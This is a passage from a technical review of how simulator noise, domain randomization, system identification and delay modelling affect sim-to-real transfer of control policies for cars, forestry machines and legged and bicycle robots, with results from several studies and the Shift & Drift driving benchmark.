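On the real car, the chosen policy averaged 5.77 seconds per lap. Model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans the next few seconds with a vehicle model, averaged 5.80, and an expert human driver averaged 5.94. An extra tenth of a second per lap would have made the policy slower than MPC. MPC was the safest of the three, with an off-track error of 0.0008 metre-seconds per lap, compared with 0.0022 for the policy and 0.0197 for the human. A team whose track has walls instead of painted lines might prefer a wider setting.

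Randomizing all the parameters gave slower laps and a larger off-track error than randomizing friction alone. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute both to the caution of a policy without memory, but caution explains only the slower laps, not the larger off-track error. Perhaps no single way of steering suits cars with very different weight distributions, or the task was harder to learn.

The right σ also depends on the rest of the design. The chosen policy set the rate at which the wheel speed changed. Another policy, trained with the same setup, set the wheel speed directly. It did about equally well in simulation, but on the real car it ran more than 20 centimetres over the edge and couldn't finish ten laps without crashing. A policy trained without a model of the lag in the steering and motor averaged 6.79 seconds per lap, about a second slower. Czechmanowski and colleagues conclude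 that randomization cannot fully make up for an inaccurate model.

### Noise bounds from recorded errors

An earlier racing project set its noise from measurements. Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, trained a policy for a 1:43-scale car that reaches over 3 m/s on an 18-metre track with 13 turns. Their simulator used a bicycle model with tyre forces and multiplied its predictions by a random factor:

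rate of change of s = f(s, a) · (1 + ε).

The noise applied only to the forward speed, the sideways speed and the rate of turning. The model was used to predict each state in recordings of the real car from the one before, and the bounds for the noise term ε were chosen to include about 80% of these one-step prediction errors.

Wider noise bounds, covering all the recorded errors or more, produced overcautious policies. The policy trained without noise couldn't complete a single lap in the real car. The study gives no lap times for either case.

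For forward speed, ε was drawn uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5, so the factor 1 + ε ranged from −0.5 to 2.5. The factor was negative in a sixth of draws, which made the simulated car slow down when it should have sped up, or the reverse. The simulator drew a new ε at each of its 100 steps per second, so most of this noise cancelled out. Averaged over a second, the factor was typically 9% away from 1.

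This shows a weakness in setting noise from one-step errors. Suppose the real motor is always 20% weaker than the simulated one. That error is tiny compared with the bounds at any single step, but over a second it is still 20%, more than twice the typical effect of the noise. One-step errors can also be too large, because they include measurement error. If each speed estimate is off by 0.01 m/s, the difference between two successive estimates is off by about 0.014 m/s. Over a 0.01-second step, this looks like an unexplained acceleration of 1.4 m/s².

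The 80% figure is a reasonable starting point for another team, but it may not suit a different setup because it came from one car, one step length and one way of estimating speed.

Noise of the right size also didn't guarantee good transfer. Chisari and colleagues trained several policies with the same noise and penalized one of them for rapid changes of steering and throttle. In the noisy simulator, this policy averaged 9.8 seconds per lap and the one without the penalty averaged 10.0. On the real car, they averaged 11.4 and 13.5 seconds, while MPC took 10.6. The penalty therefore reduced lap time by about two seconds on the real car, but by only 0.2 seconds in the simulator.

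They also penalized the policy for braking or accelerating hard while cornering, because their simulator didn't model how tyres behave in those conditions. Jakobi instead used extreme noise for the unreliable parts of a simulator. A penalty is easier to control, but the designer has to know where the model is unreliable.

### Wider ranges in simulated tests

Hardware studies can rarely afford to test many noise levels. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, did so in simulation, with three learning algorithms on 18 tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. They trained without randomization and with four widths, varying mass, damping, motor strength, friction and the lengths of the robot's parts. The factor for mass, for example, had these ranges:

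| Randomization | Range for mass |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 |

Every policy was then tested on two fixed sets of 15 altered robots. In one set, the parameters stayed within the narrow ranges. In the other, they were outside the narrow ranges but inside the broad ones, with masses 15% to 30% above or below normal.

On the nearby robots, narrow randomization often beat none, and widening it further could undo the gain, which fits the usual pattern. The results for the more distant robots fit it less well. Broad and extensive randomization had covered those robots in training but didn't consistently beat the two smaller widths on them. In the finger-spin task, narrow randomization worked well on robots entirely outside its training range.

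Covering the test conditions in training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. Hamed and colleagues suggest that broad randomization makes the task harder and gives the policy less experience with any particular kind of robot. If the simulator draws the five factors independently, only 2.7% of robots under broad randomization have all five within the narrow ranges. Under extensive randomization, the share falls to 0.16%, or about one in 600.

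None of the three algorithms handled randomization consistently better than the others. The best randomization width varied by task, so a value from another project is a weak guide. The transfer scores come from the best training run for each condition, so they don't show whether wide randomization makes training less reliable, which would matter to an engineer who can do only one run.

A much smaller comparison found a large benefit from modest randomization. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained two policies to make a simulated four-rotor drone balance an inverted pendulum. One trained with fixed physical parameters. For the other, the simulator changed the mass, inertia and motor response times every ten episodes, by up to 10% in either direction.

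| Policy | Average reward in training | Average reward in 1,000 randomized tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 428 | 440 |
| Randomized parameters | 398 | 643 |

The policy trained with randomization scored 46% higher than the fixed-parameter policy under altered dynamics, although individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 176 and 232 in the randomized tests. Its training score was 7% lower, but this is weak evidence of a loss in clean conditions because one policy trained in a fixed simulator and the other in a randomized one. The training scores also probably include exploration or the early part of learning, since even the fixed-parameter policy scored slightly higher in the randomized tests than in its own training. Measuring the loss in clean conditions would have required running both finished policies with the normal parameters.

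A difference of 7% could also be chance. In a separate hovering experiment, Haridevan and colleagues trained five policies that differed only in random seed, and the standard deviation of the final returns was 7% of the average.

### Noise and a standard driving benchmark

In *DriveZero*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a case in which removing noise raised the score of a driving system from the car maker Xiaomi. They tested the system on nuPlan, a benchmark that builds simulated traffic from recorded drives and scores progress, safety and comfort from 0 to 100. In one set of experiments, they trained the policy by self-play.

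Some versions trained with three perturbations: noise in the vehicle dynamics, gaps in the policy's record of past motion, and cars ahead that occasionally braked to a stop at up to 10 m/s². Some also used an additional form of data augmentation. These are the average scores over six tests:

| Training | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 93.11 | 92.24 |
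| All three perturbations | 92.29 | 92.40 |

The version with neither perturbations nor augmentation scored highest. Removing the perturbations raised the score by 0.82 points without augmentation but lowered it by 0.16 points with augmentation, so it is uncertain whether perturbations lower the score even in clean conditions. Nearly all of the 0.82-point gain came from two collections of fewer than 300 scenarios each. On the largest collection, which has 1,118 scenarios, the scores without augmentation differed by less than 0.1 points on average.

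The experiment cannot show how dynamics noise affects robustness, for two reasons. The researchers removed all three perturbations together, so the change in score may have come from the braking cars or the gaps in the record. More importantly, the standard nuPlan tests don't alter how the policy's own car responds to commands. In such tests, learning to handle weak brakes or delayed steering doesn't raise a policy's score, but any caution it has acquired still lowers it.

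*DriveZero* reports extensive randomization during training for the version that drove real cars in traffic, so the developers don't seem to have concluded that noise is harmful. However, the paper includes no road test of a version trained without randomization.

### Choosing noise from measured errors

The evidence supports a moderate level of noise based on measurements more than it supports any particular number. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of university lecture notes, gives similar advice: identify the important dynamics first, then randomize only the uncertainty that remains. Combined with the experiments above, this leads to the following procedure:

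1. Record the real vehicle in the manoeuvres it will have to perform, on several days and with different loads. Keep some recordings aside.
2. Fit the simulator to the rest. Replay the recorded commands in it and measure how far the simulated vehicle departs from the real one after a tenth of a second, one second and several seconds.
3. Correct any error that always has the same direction and size. It belongs in the model, not in the noise.
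4. Represent differences between runs with parameters or offsets that stay fixed for an episode, and rapid variation within a run with per-step noise.
5. Train policies with no noise, half the measured amount, the full amount and double.
6. Test every policy both with the normal parameters and with altered ones that it did not meet in training.

Measuring at several time spans makes it possible to separate the two kinds of variation in the fourth step. Suppose the simulator's speed predictions suffer from independent acceleration noise of size σ and from an offset of typical size b that differs between runs. With time steps of length Δt, the typical speed error e after T seconds satisfies

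e² = σ² · Δt · T + b² · T².

Dividing by T gives a straight line, e² / T = σ² · Δt + b² · T. The intercept gives σ and the slope gives b. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a typical error of 0.19 m/s after one second and 0.51 m/s after four, σ is about 0.5 m/s² and b is about 0.1 m/s².

A designer who looked only at single-step errors would miss the offset almost entirely. The typical error after one step is 0.051 m/s, which is consistent with independent noise of 0.51 m/s². After 20 seconds, that noise produces an error of about 0.7 m/s, but the real error is about 2.1 m/s. A policy trained with that noise would therefore experience only about a third of the drift that occurs on the road.

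Lee also recommends preserving the dependencies between parameters, such as a van's mass and inertia. If the simulator includes vans with physically impossible combinations, the policy learns to drive more slowly to guard against them.

The choice between the trained policies depends on how serious a failure would be. One sensible rule is to set the highest acceptable crash rate under altered parameters and, among the policies that meet it, choose the one that is fastest in clean conditions. Small differences between noise levels take many training runs to detect. If returns vary by 7% between seeds, as in the hovering experiment, it takes about 16 runs at each level for a 5% difference to reach twice its standard error.

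### Curricula and adaptive ranges

A curriculum starts with little noise and increases it as the policy improves. It helps when the learner could eventually handle the full noise but gets no useful experience from it at the start. Pan and colleagues had this problem in their racing simulator, where the policy earned no reward until they delayed the disturbances.

Lee warns against raising the difficulty so quickly that the policy stops succeeding, and recommends keeping some easy cases throughout training so that the policy doesn't forget how to handle them. The last stage also has to cover the conditions expected on the real vehicle, or the policy will have learned to handle the training stages but not the real task.

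A curriculum changes how the learner reaches the final noise level, but the best policy at that level stays the same, so the caution remains. If the final range includes cars with 80% of normal grip, a policy without memory still has to corner slowly enough for them.

Adaptive methods choose the parameter ranges automatically. Automatic domain randomization, which Hamed and colleagues give as an example, widens a parameter's range once the policy succeeds near the edge of that range, so the designer doesn't have to guess a schedule. But the final range depends on what the policy can learn and may be far wider than the real vehicle's variation, so measured errors should set an upper limit.

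Other methods, such as the fitted distributions of Fickinger and colleagues, adapt the ranges to data from the vehicle. They are most useful when the team keeps collecting recordings and can retrain. The range should shrink only for quantities that stay constant, such as the wheelbase, and not for a delivery van's load, which varies.

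## Noise compared with a more accurate simulator

Engineers can also use recordings of a real vehicle to correct the simulator, which leaves less error to compensate for with noise. In the LQR example where the real car responds three times as strongly to steering as the simulated one, training with noise in the steering response cut the control cost from 5.11 to 1.67. If the simulator had the correct steering strength, a policy trained without noise would reach the lowest possible cost, 1.10.

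That policy suits only the car the engineers measured. Its gain is 0.30, which gives a cost of 2.12 on a car with ordinary steering, 31% more than necessary. A more accurate simulator therefore helps only if engineers can measure the error and the error stays the same afterwards.

### Fitting a simulator to a vehicle

System identification means choosing a simulator's constants so that it reproduces recordings of the real system. Engineers send a series of commands to the vehicle, replay the same commands in the simulator, and look for the constants θ that minimize

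Σ | s_real(t) − s_sim(t; θ) |²,

where the sum covers all recorded times and s_sim(t; θ) is the state that the simulator reaches with constants θ. A computer can search for θ, or a person can adjust it by hand.

The simplest test is a step, in which the steering command jumps from 0 to 10 degrees and stays there. Suppose the wheels don't move for 0.1 seconds and reach 6.3 degrees 0.15 seconds after that. A lag completes 63% of the turn in one time constant, so the recording gives a delay d of 0.1 seconds and a time constant T of 0.15 seconds. The actuator model is then

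dδ/dt = (δ_ref(t − d) − δ(t)) / T,

which is the lag equation of Ilie and colleagues with a delay added.

Complicated machines take much more work to simulate accurately. Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies for a six-wheeled forestry vehicle that weighs 31 tonnes fully loaded. The hydraulic cylinders that steer it and raise or lower each wheel respond slowly and affect one another. The team tuned about 50 constants by hand, including 14 for the steering and 24 for the suspension arms, until the simulated machine responded to test commands much as the real one did. They set aside some recordings to check the result.

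The team also left some known errors in the simulator. For example, the real machine extends its rear suspension arms faster than its front ones. Separate controller settings for each section would have reduced this error, but the team feared that so many constants would overfit a few recordings.

### Why delays need their own model

If a command takes d steps to act, the car in the LQR example follows

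x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t − d).

A policy trained without the delay still responds to the current error. The table shows what happens to the error, or to the size of its swings, at each step:

| Delay | Gain 0.618 (trained without noise) | Gain 0.5 (trained with noise in the steering response) |
|---|---|---|
| None | shrinks by 62% | shrinks by 50% |
| 1 step | shrinks by 21% | shrinks by 29% |
| 2 steps | swings forever | shrinks by 6% |
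| 3 steps | grows by 7% | grows by 2% |

Independent additive noise gives no protection, because it leaves the best gain at 0.618. Noise in the steering response makes control gentler, which helps with a two-step delay but not with a three-step one.

Simulating the delay works much better if the policy has a memory of its recent commands. It can then add up the commands that haven't taken effect yet, predict the car's position when the next command takes effect, and apply the gain of 0.618 to the predicted error. Once the first command takes effect, the error shrinks by 62% per step, however long the delay is.

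A simulator can delay commands by holding each one in a queue for d steps. On the forestry vehicle, the delay varies because each hydraulic actuator's response depends on what the others are doing. Wiberg and colleagues measured delays of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for the throttle, 0.2 to 0.5 for the steering and 0.1 to 0.2 for the suspension. They drew delays from these ranges for each training episode. The policy acted ten times per second and received its last eight observations, enough to cover the longest delay. At 0.8 m/s, the vehicle travels 0.56 metres in 0.7 seconds, nearly twice the 0.3-metre accuracy the task required.

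### Tests on the forestry vehicle

The team used the same fitted simulator to train policies in three ways:

- policy A without delays or sensor noise
- policy B in the same conditions, but with a penalty for abrupt commands
- policies C1 and C2 with the penalty, the measured delays and realistic sensor noise

Policy A scored best in simulated driving on level ground, even when the researchers added noise and delays to the test. On the real machine its score dropped sharply. It had learned to switch the throttle and steering rapidly between extremes, and the researchers could hear that the hydraulic motors had trouble building up and releasing pressure. A fault in the positioning system spoiled its turning tests, so its real score covers only straight driving.

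Policy A lacked both the penalty and the delays, so its failure can't be attributed to the missing delays alone. Comparing B with C1 and C2 is fairer because all three had the penalty. In three real tests, B followed a wavering path and reached its target once, while C1 reached it twice and C2 all three times, both more smoothly. There were few tests, but the results support the team's conclusion that including delays improved transfer most. In simulated tests, sensor noise made little difference to any policy.

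The C policies needed both approaches. System identification gave them the machine's typical response, and the random delays covered the part that the team couldn't predict. The simulator also had some accidental noise, because its rigid wheels made the load on the suspension fluctuate more than it did on the real machine. Wiberg and colleagues think this noise helped the policies in the same way as deliberate randomization.

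### A robot that transferred without randomization

Randomization has proved unnecessary for some machines. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the four-legged robot Laikago with all physical constants fixed. The policies made the real robot trot and pace without further training, which an earlier project with the same robot had failed to achieve.

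The conditions were favourable. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the real delay was usually under 4 milliseconds. In simulation, the policies stayed upright with delays of up to 17 milliseconds and carried an extra 9 kg when trotting and 20 kg when pacing. The real robot tolerated delays of up to 16 milliseconds and carried an extra 10 kg when trotting and 8 kg when pacing. There was still a sim-to-real gap, especially in pacing, but the task had enough margin for error to accommodate it.

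Two design choices were also essential. The policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and the joints were soft. Each joint's motor produced

torque = k_p · (target angle − actual angle) − k_d · joint speed,

with k_p set to 40. A soft joint gives way if a foot touches the ground too early, whereas a stiff one pushes hard towards its target angle. When the researchers raised k_p to 160 or removed the velocity estimate, the policies failed on the real robot. Randomizing mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay did not rescue them.

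Randomization also reduced performance in some ways. With the original design, it lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. In simulated pacing without the velocity estimate, randomized policies tolerated a delay of 38 milliseconds, compared with 12 for policies trained without randomization, but this didn't help on the robot, where the delay was only 4 milliseconds. The randomized policies could carry only 9 kg, compared with 18 kg for the others, even though the body's mass was one of the randomized quantities.

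Randomizing only the delay worked better. With the original design, a policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on hardware. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend finding out which errors a policy is sensitive to and randomizing only those.

The researchers tested only one policy per gait on the real robot and counted staying upright for ten seconds as success. Training included exploration noise, so the policies had encountered small deviations even with fixed physics. The researchers expect a larger gap in running and jumping.

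### A bicycle robot that needed noise

Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, had the opposite experience with a two-wheeled robot that rides mountain-bike trails. For one comparison, they trained a policy with their usual randomization and sensor noise and another with neither. Both then rode 4,000 simulated runs at each of five difficulty levels, with no randomization. These are the shares of runs in which the robot survived:

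| Difficulty | Trained with randomization and noise | Trained with neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 94% | 95% |
| 2 | 93% | 97% |
| 3 | 92% | 97% |
| 4 | 86% | 94% |
| 5 (hardest) | 78% | 88% |

The policy trained without noise survived more often at every level, though it was slightly slower. On the real robot, however, policies trained without noise vibrated strongly and fell at once, a failure that could not be foreseen from the simulated results.

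The paper reports the hardware result in one sentence and doesn't give the number of trials. Each simulated policy came from one training run, so some of the difference in survival may be due to chance. The team also removed random pushes, errors in the sensor readings, and variation in friction, mass and centre of gravity all at once.

The vibrations suggest that sensor noise was important. In the LQR example, observation noise lowers the best gain for a policy without memory. If a policy is trained with perfect measurements, nothing in training keeps its gain low, and on a real robot it may answer every small measurement error with a sharp correction, which a balancing bicycle tolerates poorly. More accurate tyre or actuator models in the simulator would not have solved this problem.

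Randomization didn't remove every error either. Jenelten and colleagues' final policy, trained with noise, took 6.1 seconds per lap of an indoor circuit in simulation and 6.85 seconds on the real robot. They attribute the difference to inaccurate actuator models and rolling resistance, the kind of error system identification is meant to correct. On the outdoor trail, 20 of the 67 failures they analysed began with wheel slip, even though they had varied friction during training.

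### Simulators that learn their own noise

Engineers can also fit the physics and the noise together. Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for two full-size cars, a modified Toyota GR Supra and a Lexus LC 500. Their simulator is a neural stochastic differential equation, which means an equation of motion with a random term in which neural networks supply some of the parts:

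dx = f(x, u) · dt + Σ(x, u) · dW.

Here x contains the car's yaw rate, speed, sideslip angle and rear wheel speed, and u contains the steering and engine torque. The function f is a single-track vehicle model with tyre forces learned from data. The last term adds independent random shocks dW, scaled by a small network Σ. In a simulation with time step Δt, this becomes

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x, u) · Δt + Σ(x, u) · √Δt · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1).

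Because Σ depends on the state and the command, the noise can be weak in a steady turn and strong when the rear tyres are sliding fast. With ordinary Gaussian noise, the designer chooses a single σ for all situations.

The fitting method chooses the noise by how well it matches the prediction errors. For a single quantity with prediction error e and noise σ, it minimizes the average of

e² / σ² + ln σ².

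The first term penalizes an overconfident model, and the second penalizes a needlessly uncertain one. If errors are typically 0.2, the score is −0.6 for σ = 0.1, −2.2 for σ = 0.2 and −1.6 for σ = 0.4. The score is lowest at σ = 0.2, the true size of the errors.

The team recorded 17 drifting attempts with the Supra and 21 with the Lexus, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds. Policies trained in the fitted simulators then drifted the real cars without further training. They had to slide the cars past marked points, some only half a metre from the edge of the track. The Supra reached sideslip angles of up to 63 degrees and averaged 17 to 39 centimetres from the points, depending on the course. The Lexus, which had slower actuators, reached 45 degrees and averaged 10 centimetres from the points on a circle and 24 on a figure of eight.

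Djeumou and colleagues argue that a model with fitted noise makes explicit randomization unnecessary. Their results are strong, but they also varied the time step at random and penalized policies whose commands changed sharply with small changes in the observations. They didn't train a policy without the noise term, so its contribution is unknown.

A policy trained on a simulator fitted to one type of tyre often spun the Lexus or left the track when the car had the other type. The learned noise didn't protect the policy against this lasting error, probably because the noise consists of independent shocks. A policy trained on a simulator fitted to data from both types drifted on either without spinning. It was less accurate and more cautious on the type that had supplied only 7 of the 21 recordings.

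### Prediction error and the quality of the policy

*Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) is evidence against choosing a simulator only by how accurately it predicts the vehicle's motion. Gu, Chitta and colleagues treated BeamNG.tech, a detailed but slow driving simulator, as the real world. They trained fast learned models to imitate it, trained policies in those models, and then ran the policies in BeamNG.

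The policies trained in learned models instead of BeamNG because BeamNG was too slow. It ran about 2 training steps per second, while the learned models ran about 6,000. A policy needed 150 million steps, which took 7 hours in a learned model and would have taken more than two years in BeamNG.

The researchers compared three models on ordinary asphalt. One was a kinematic bicycle model with learned throttle and steering responses. Another added tyre forces and kept its physical constants within plausible limits. The third was a transformer, a general-purpose neural network with no built-in physics. The policies then drove a 2.8-kilometre racing circuit in BeamNG:

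| Training model | Model's prediction error after 1 s | Policy's position error | Policy's heading error | Average steering change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.54 m | 0.99 m | 0.01 rad | 0.018 |
| Tyre forces | 0.33 m | 0.89 m | 0.01 rad | 0.007 |
| Transformer | 0.21 m | 0.95 m | 0.02 rad | 0.034 |

The steering scale runs from −1 to 1. The transformer predicted best, but the policy trained on it steered nearly five times as jerkily as the one trained with tyre forces, and more jerkily than the one trained on the bicycle model. The policies differed mainly in smoothness, since all three finished the lap and stayed about equally close to the line.

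Gu and colleagues suggest that a flexible model has small flaws that a policy can learn to exploit. A prediction test can miss these flaws because it uses recordings of a human driver, and a policy in training soon tries manoeuvres that the human never did. Noise might make the flaws harder to exploit, but the study doesn't test this.

Simulator accuracy on asphalt also didn't prepare the policies for ice. The researchers put seven icy patches on the circuit and measured how far each policy drove before it lost control. With a version of the tyre-force model that had learned corrections for each surface, policies trained on asphalt alone averaged 40% of a lap, and those trained on both asphalt and ice averaged 83%. With the transformer, the figures were 19% and 59%. Switching between surfaces at random during training, which is a form of randomization, increased the distance more than any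 choice of model did.

In the tyre-force model with corrections, a policy that was given the surface type completed only 29% of a lap, compared with 83% for one that had to infer the surface from the car's motion. Gu and colleagues think the informed policy relied on the model's imperfect version of ice. There was a similar risk in the braking example if the policy received the wrong brake strength. All of these results come from one simulator imitating another, so they don't show how the policies would behave on a real road.

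### Separating planning from control

A designer can also reduce how much of the policy depends on the vehicle's physics by splitting it into a planner, which chooses a path or a target speed, and a controller, which works out the steering and throttle to achieve it. Only the controller then needs realistic simulated tyres during training. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* trains only the planner, while Gu and colleagues train only the controller, which receives the next ten points of a path.

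A controller with feedback corrects many modelling errors, just as it can cancel noise added in training. Suppose a real car's throttle has only 80% of its simulated strength, and a policy wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² for 5 seconds. If it sends the acceleration directly, the simulated car reaches 10 m/s and the real one 8 m/s. Now let the policy send a rising target speed v_ref instead, with a controller that sets

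acceleration = g · 2 · (v_ref − v),

where g is 1 in the simulator and 0.8 on the road. The simulated car settles 1 m/s behind the target and the real one 1.25 m/s behind. The gap between simulation and reality shrinks from 2 m/s to 0.25.

Wiberg and colleagues credit part of their success to controllers of this kind, which moved the forestry vehicle's actuators to the positions that the policy chose. But the controller has to suit the task. On the four-legged robot, stiff joints followed their targets more closely but transferred worse. A planner trained with the wrong friction will also still plan corners that the vehicle can't take, because no controller can give the tyres more grip than they have.

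Separating steering from route choice can also reduce performance. Jenelten and colleagues compared a single policy that handles both with a learned planner that sent speed and turning commands to an older riding policy. In simulation, the single policy survived 99% of runs on the easiest trails and 91% on the hardest, at an average of 3.3 m/s. The best two-part system survived 85% on the easiest and 46% on the hardest, at 2.2 m/s. The interface may be partly responsible, because a planner that can only set a speed and a turning rate can't prepare the robot's body for a jump.

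However, the comparison favours the single policy because it trained on the same kinds of trail as the test, while the older riding policy had trained on different terrain and stayed fixed when the planner was added. The tests also used an unperturbed simulator, so they don't show which system's performance would drop more on a real trail.

### Conditions that favour each approach

Measurement is most valuable for a single vehicle that drives near its limits in known conditions. In the earlier racing calculation, narrowing the spread in grip from 10% to 2% saved more than half a second per lap. A team that measures the grip before each session could gain most of that time, while adding noise to the simulator could only make the car slower.

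Randomization has the advantage when one policy has to drive many vehicles, or one vehicle whose load or tyres change. A manufacturer can't fit a simulator to every van it sells, but it can set the randomization ranges from measurements of a sample. If a simulator is fitted only on dry asphalt, there is no more reason to trust it on ice than an unfitted one.

Training should include sensor noise whenever the policy reacts directly to noisy measurements, however accurate the simulator's physics are. This applies especially to unstable vehicles such as the bicycle robot. For delays, the simulator should first use a model based on measurements, and add random variation only where the real delay varies.

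Sometimes a policy already tolerates more error than the vehicle has. Engineers can check this in simulation by changing one quantity at a time until the policy fails. Xie and colleagues did this and found that their policy tolerated a delay of 17 milliseconds, while the robot's actual delay was 4 milliseconds. If the margin is that wide for every important quantity, randomization does little except make the policy more cautious. The quantities tested have to include sensor errors. Jenelten and colleagues tested their unrandomized policy only with perfect measurements, and a simulated run with noisy measurements might have revealed the vibrations before the robot fell.

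## Testing robustness before a vehicle is deployed

If training with noise makes a policy more robust, that policy should outperform one trained without noise on a vehicle that differs from every simulator used in training. Few of the experiments covered so far tested this cleanly, since many compared only one policy per condition, removed several kinds of noise at once, or tested only in the training simulator. A team can avoid these problems by planning its tests as a grid.

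### Training levels and test conditions

Each row of the grid is one of the training noise levels suggested earlier, from none to double the measured amount. The columns are test conditions, including the clean simulator, every noise level used in training, and several kinds of mismatch absent from training, such as a constant pull to one side or a slower steering motor. The team tests every policy under every condition.

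Tests on mismatches absent from training matter most, because the real vehicle will differ from the simulator in ways nobody planned for. If policies trained with noise outperform those trained without it only under the kind of noise they trained on, they have learned to handle little beyond that noise. If they do worse even under that noise, it has probably harmed learning, as in the Indoor-Training Effect study.

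Suppose a car approaches a barrier at 20 m/s, and its brakes normally slow it at 8 m/s². Three policies without memory were trained with different amounts of variation in brake strength. Each learned to start braking just early enough for the weakest brakes in its training, and to brake harder if the car is slowing too little. The table gives the time each policy takes over the last 42 metres in the clean simulator, and the speed at which the car reaches the barrier in two altered tests. One test adds 20% to the car's mass, and the other makes the brakes respond half a second late, which never happened in training.

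| Variation in training | Starts braking at | Clean time | Heavier car | Late brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 m | 3.3 s | 8.2 m/s | 12.6 m/s |
| Up to 20% | 31 m | 3.6 s | stops | 7.7 m/s |
| Up to 40% | 42 m | 4.2 s | stops | stops |

All three policies stop in time in the clean test, so a team that ran only that test would choose the fastest policy, which hits the barrier in the other two tests. The choice between the remaining two policies depends on the delay in the real brakes. The policy trained with 20% variation stops in time with a delay of up to 0.31 seconds. If the real delay is always shorter than that, the most cautious policy takes an extra half second for no benefit.

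Each row also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If average scores differ between seeds with standard deviation s_seed, and scores differ between test runs of one policy with standard deviation s_run, then S seeds with R test runs each give an average whose standard error e satisfies

e² = s_seed² / S + s_run² / (S · R).

Extra test runs shrink only the last term. With s_seed = 7 points and s_run = 20 points, testing one policy 1,000 times gives a standard error of about 7 points. Testing ten policies 100 times each reduces it to 2.3 points with the same total number of runs, but requires ten times as much training. Every policy should be tested with the same starting positions and simulated gusts, so that none gets easier conditions by chance.

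An average score can obscure rare crashes. If a policy scores 95 on 99% of runs but crashes and scores zero on the rest, its average is about 94. A policy that scores 93 on every run has a lower average but is clearly better. The results should therefore include the number of collisions and the scores for the worst test condition and the worst training seed. If the team uses the grid to choose a policy, it should test that policy again on fresh draws, because luck probably inflated its winning score.

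### The Shift & Drift benchmark

Canevaro and colleagues tested five existing driving planners under different conditions, but didn't vary how each one was trained. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner imitate recorded human driving, and PLUTO adds a rule-based stage to imitation. CaRL learned by reinforcement learning in simulation.

The tests disturbed each planner's acceleration and steering-rate commands with the independent and correlated noise described earlier, at three levels. These are the scores out of 100 on nuPlan's val14 scenarios in non-reactive mode, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does:

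| Planner | No noise | Independent: low | mid | high | Correlated: low | mid | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 67.9 | 87.8 | 72.1 | 63.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 76.5 | 88.5 | 80.1 | 70.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 63.4 | 84.3 | 68.0 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 83.0 | 68.8 | 52.0 | 79.3 | 54.5 | 42.7 |

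Without noise, the top three planners score within about a point of each other. Under strong correlated noise, CaRL leads the next best by almost 17 points, and PlanTF loses half its score. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifts from the lane centre over several seconds and crosses into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stays centred under the same kind of noise.

Correlated noise lowered the scores of every planner more than independent noise did, except for CaRL, where the difference is well within the spread of the results. The noisy scores are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations as large as 7.5 points for Diffusion Planner under strong noise. The clean scores have no spread, which suggests that the seeds changed the noise and not the training, so the results probably describe one trained copy of each planner.

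A serious safety violation sets a scenario's score to zero, but the score also includes comfort, so random accelerations can lower any policy's score without causing a crash. Discomfort can't explain much of the decline, though, since CaRL lost only 5.5 points under the strongest independent noise.

The pattern was much the same when the surrounding cars reacted to the tested car. Under strong correlated noise, CaRL's score fell from 93.1 to 85.8, and PlanTF's fell from 77.0 to 38.7.

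Canevaro and colleagues repeated the noise tests on 1,182 scenarios that they built from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco, where there are many more pedestrians and cyclists than in nuPlan. Most planners did badly there even without noise:

| Planner | New cities, no noise | New cities, strong correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 72.6 | 68.6 |
| PDM-Closed | 48.1 | 40.9 |
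| Diffusion Planner | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| PLUTO | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| PlanTF | 34.0 | 23.1 |

The scores don't really support the researchers' conclusion that noise compounds the difficulty of unfamiliar streets. Every planner lost less to noise in the new cities than on val14, both in points and as a share of its clean score. PDM-Closed, for example, lost 7 points in the new cities and 22 on val14. One reason may be that a scenario already scored at zero can't get worse. Another is that the scoring was more lenient in the new cities. Noise makes cars drift off the road, and there a car could stray 3 metres outside the drivable area before it counted as a violation, compared with 0.3 metres on val14. The researchers had good reason to relax the limits, because under the standard ones the recorded human drivers scored about 65 instead of 90. But the two sets of scores are not comparable as measures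 of robustness to noise.

The drone recordings have far fewer blind spots than recordings from sensors on a car, which matters particularly in noisy tests. Most driving datasets come from car sensors, which can't record a pedestrian hidden behind a van. If noise pushes the simulated car off the recorded route, it may enter an area that the original sensors couldn't record, and the simulator treats that area as empty. The planner may then appear safer than it would be on the real street.

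### Why the benchmark doesn't isolate noisy training

Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL learned to recover because exploration took it off course during training. This explanation is plausible and fits the LQR example, in which a learner trained without noise had almost no errors to correct. However, CaRL's result does not prove that randomness in training makes a planner robust.

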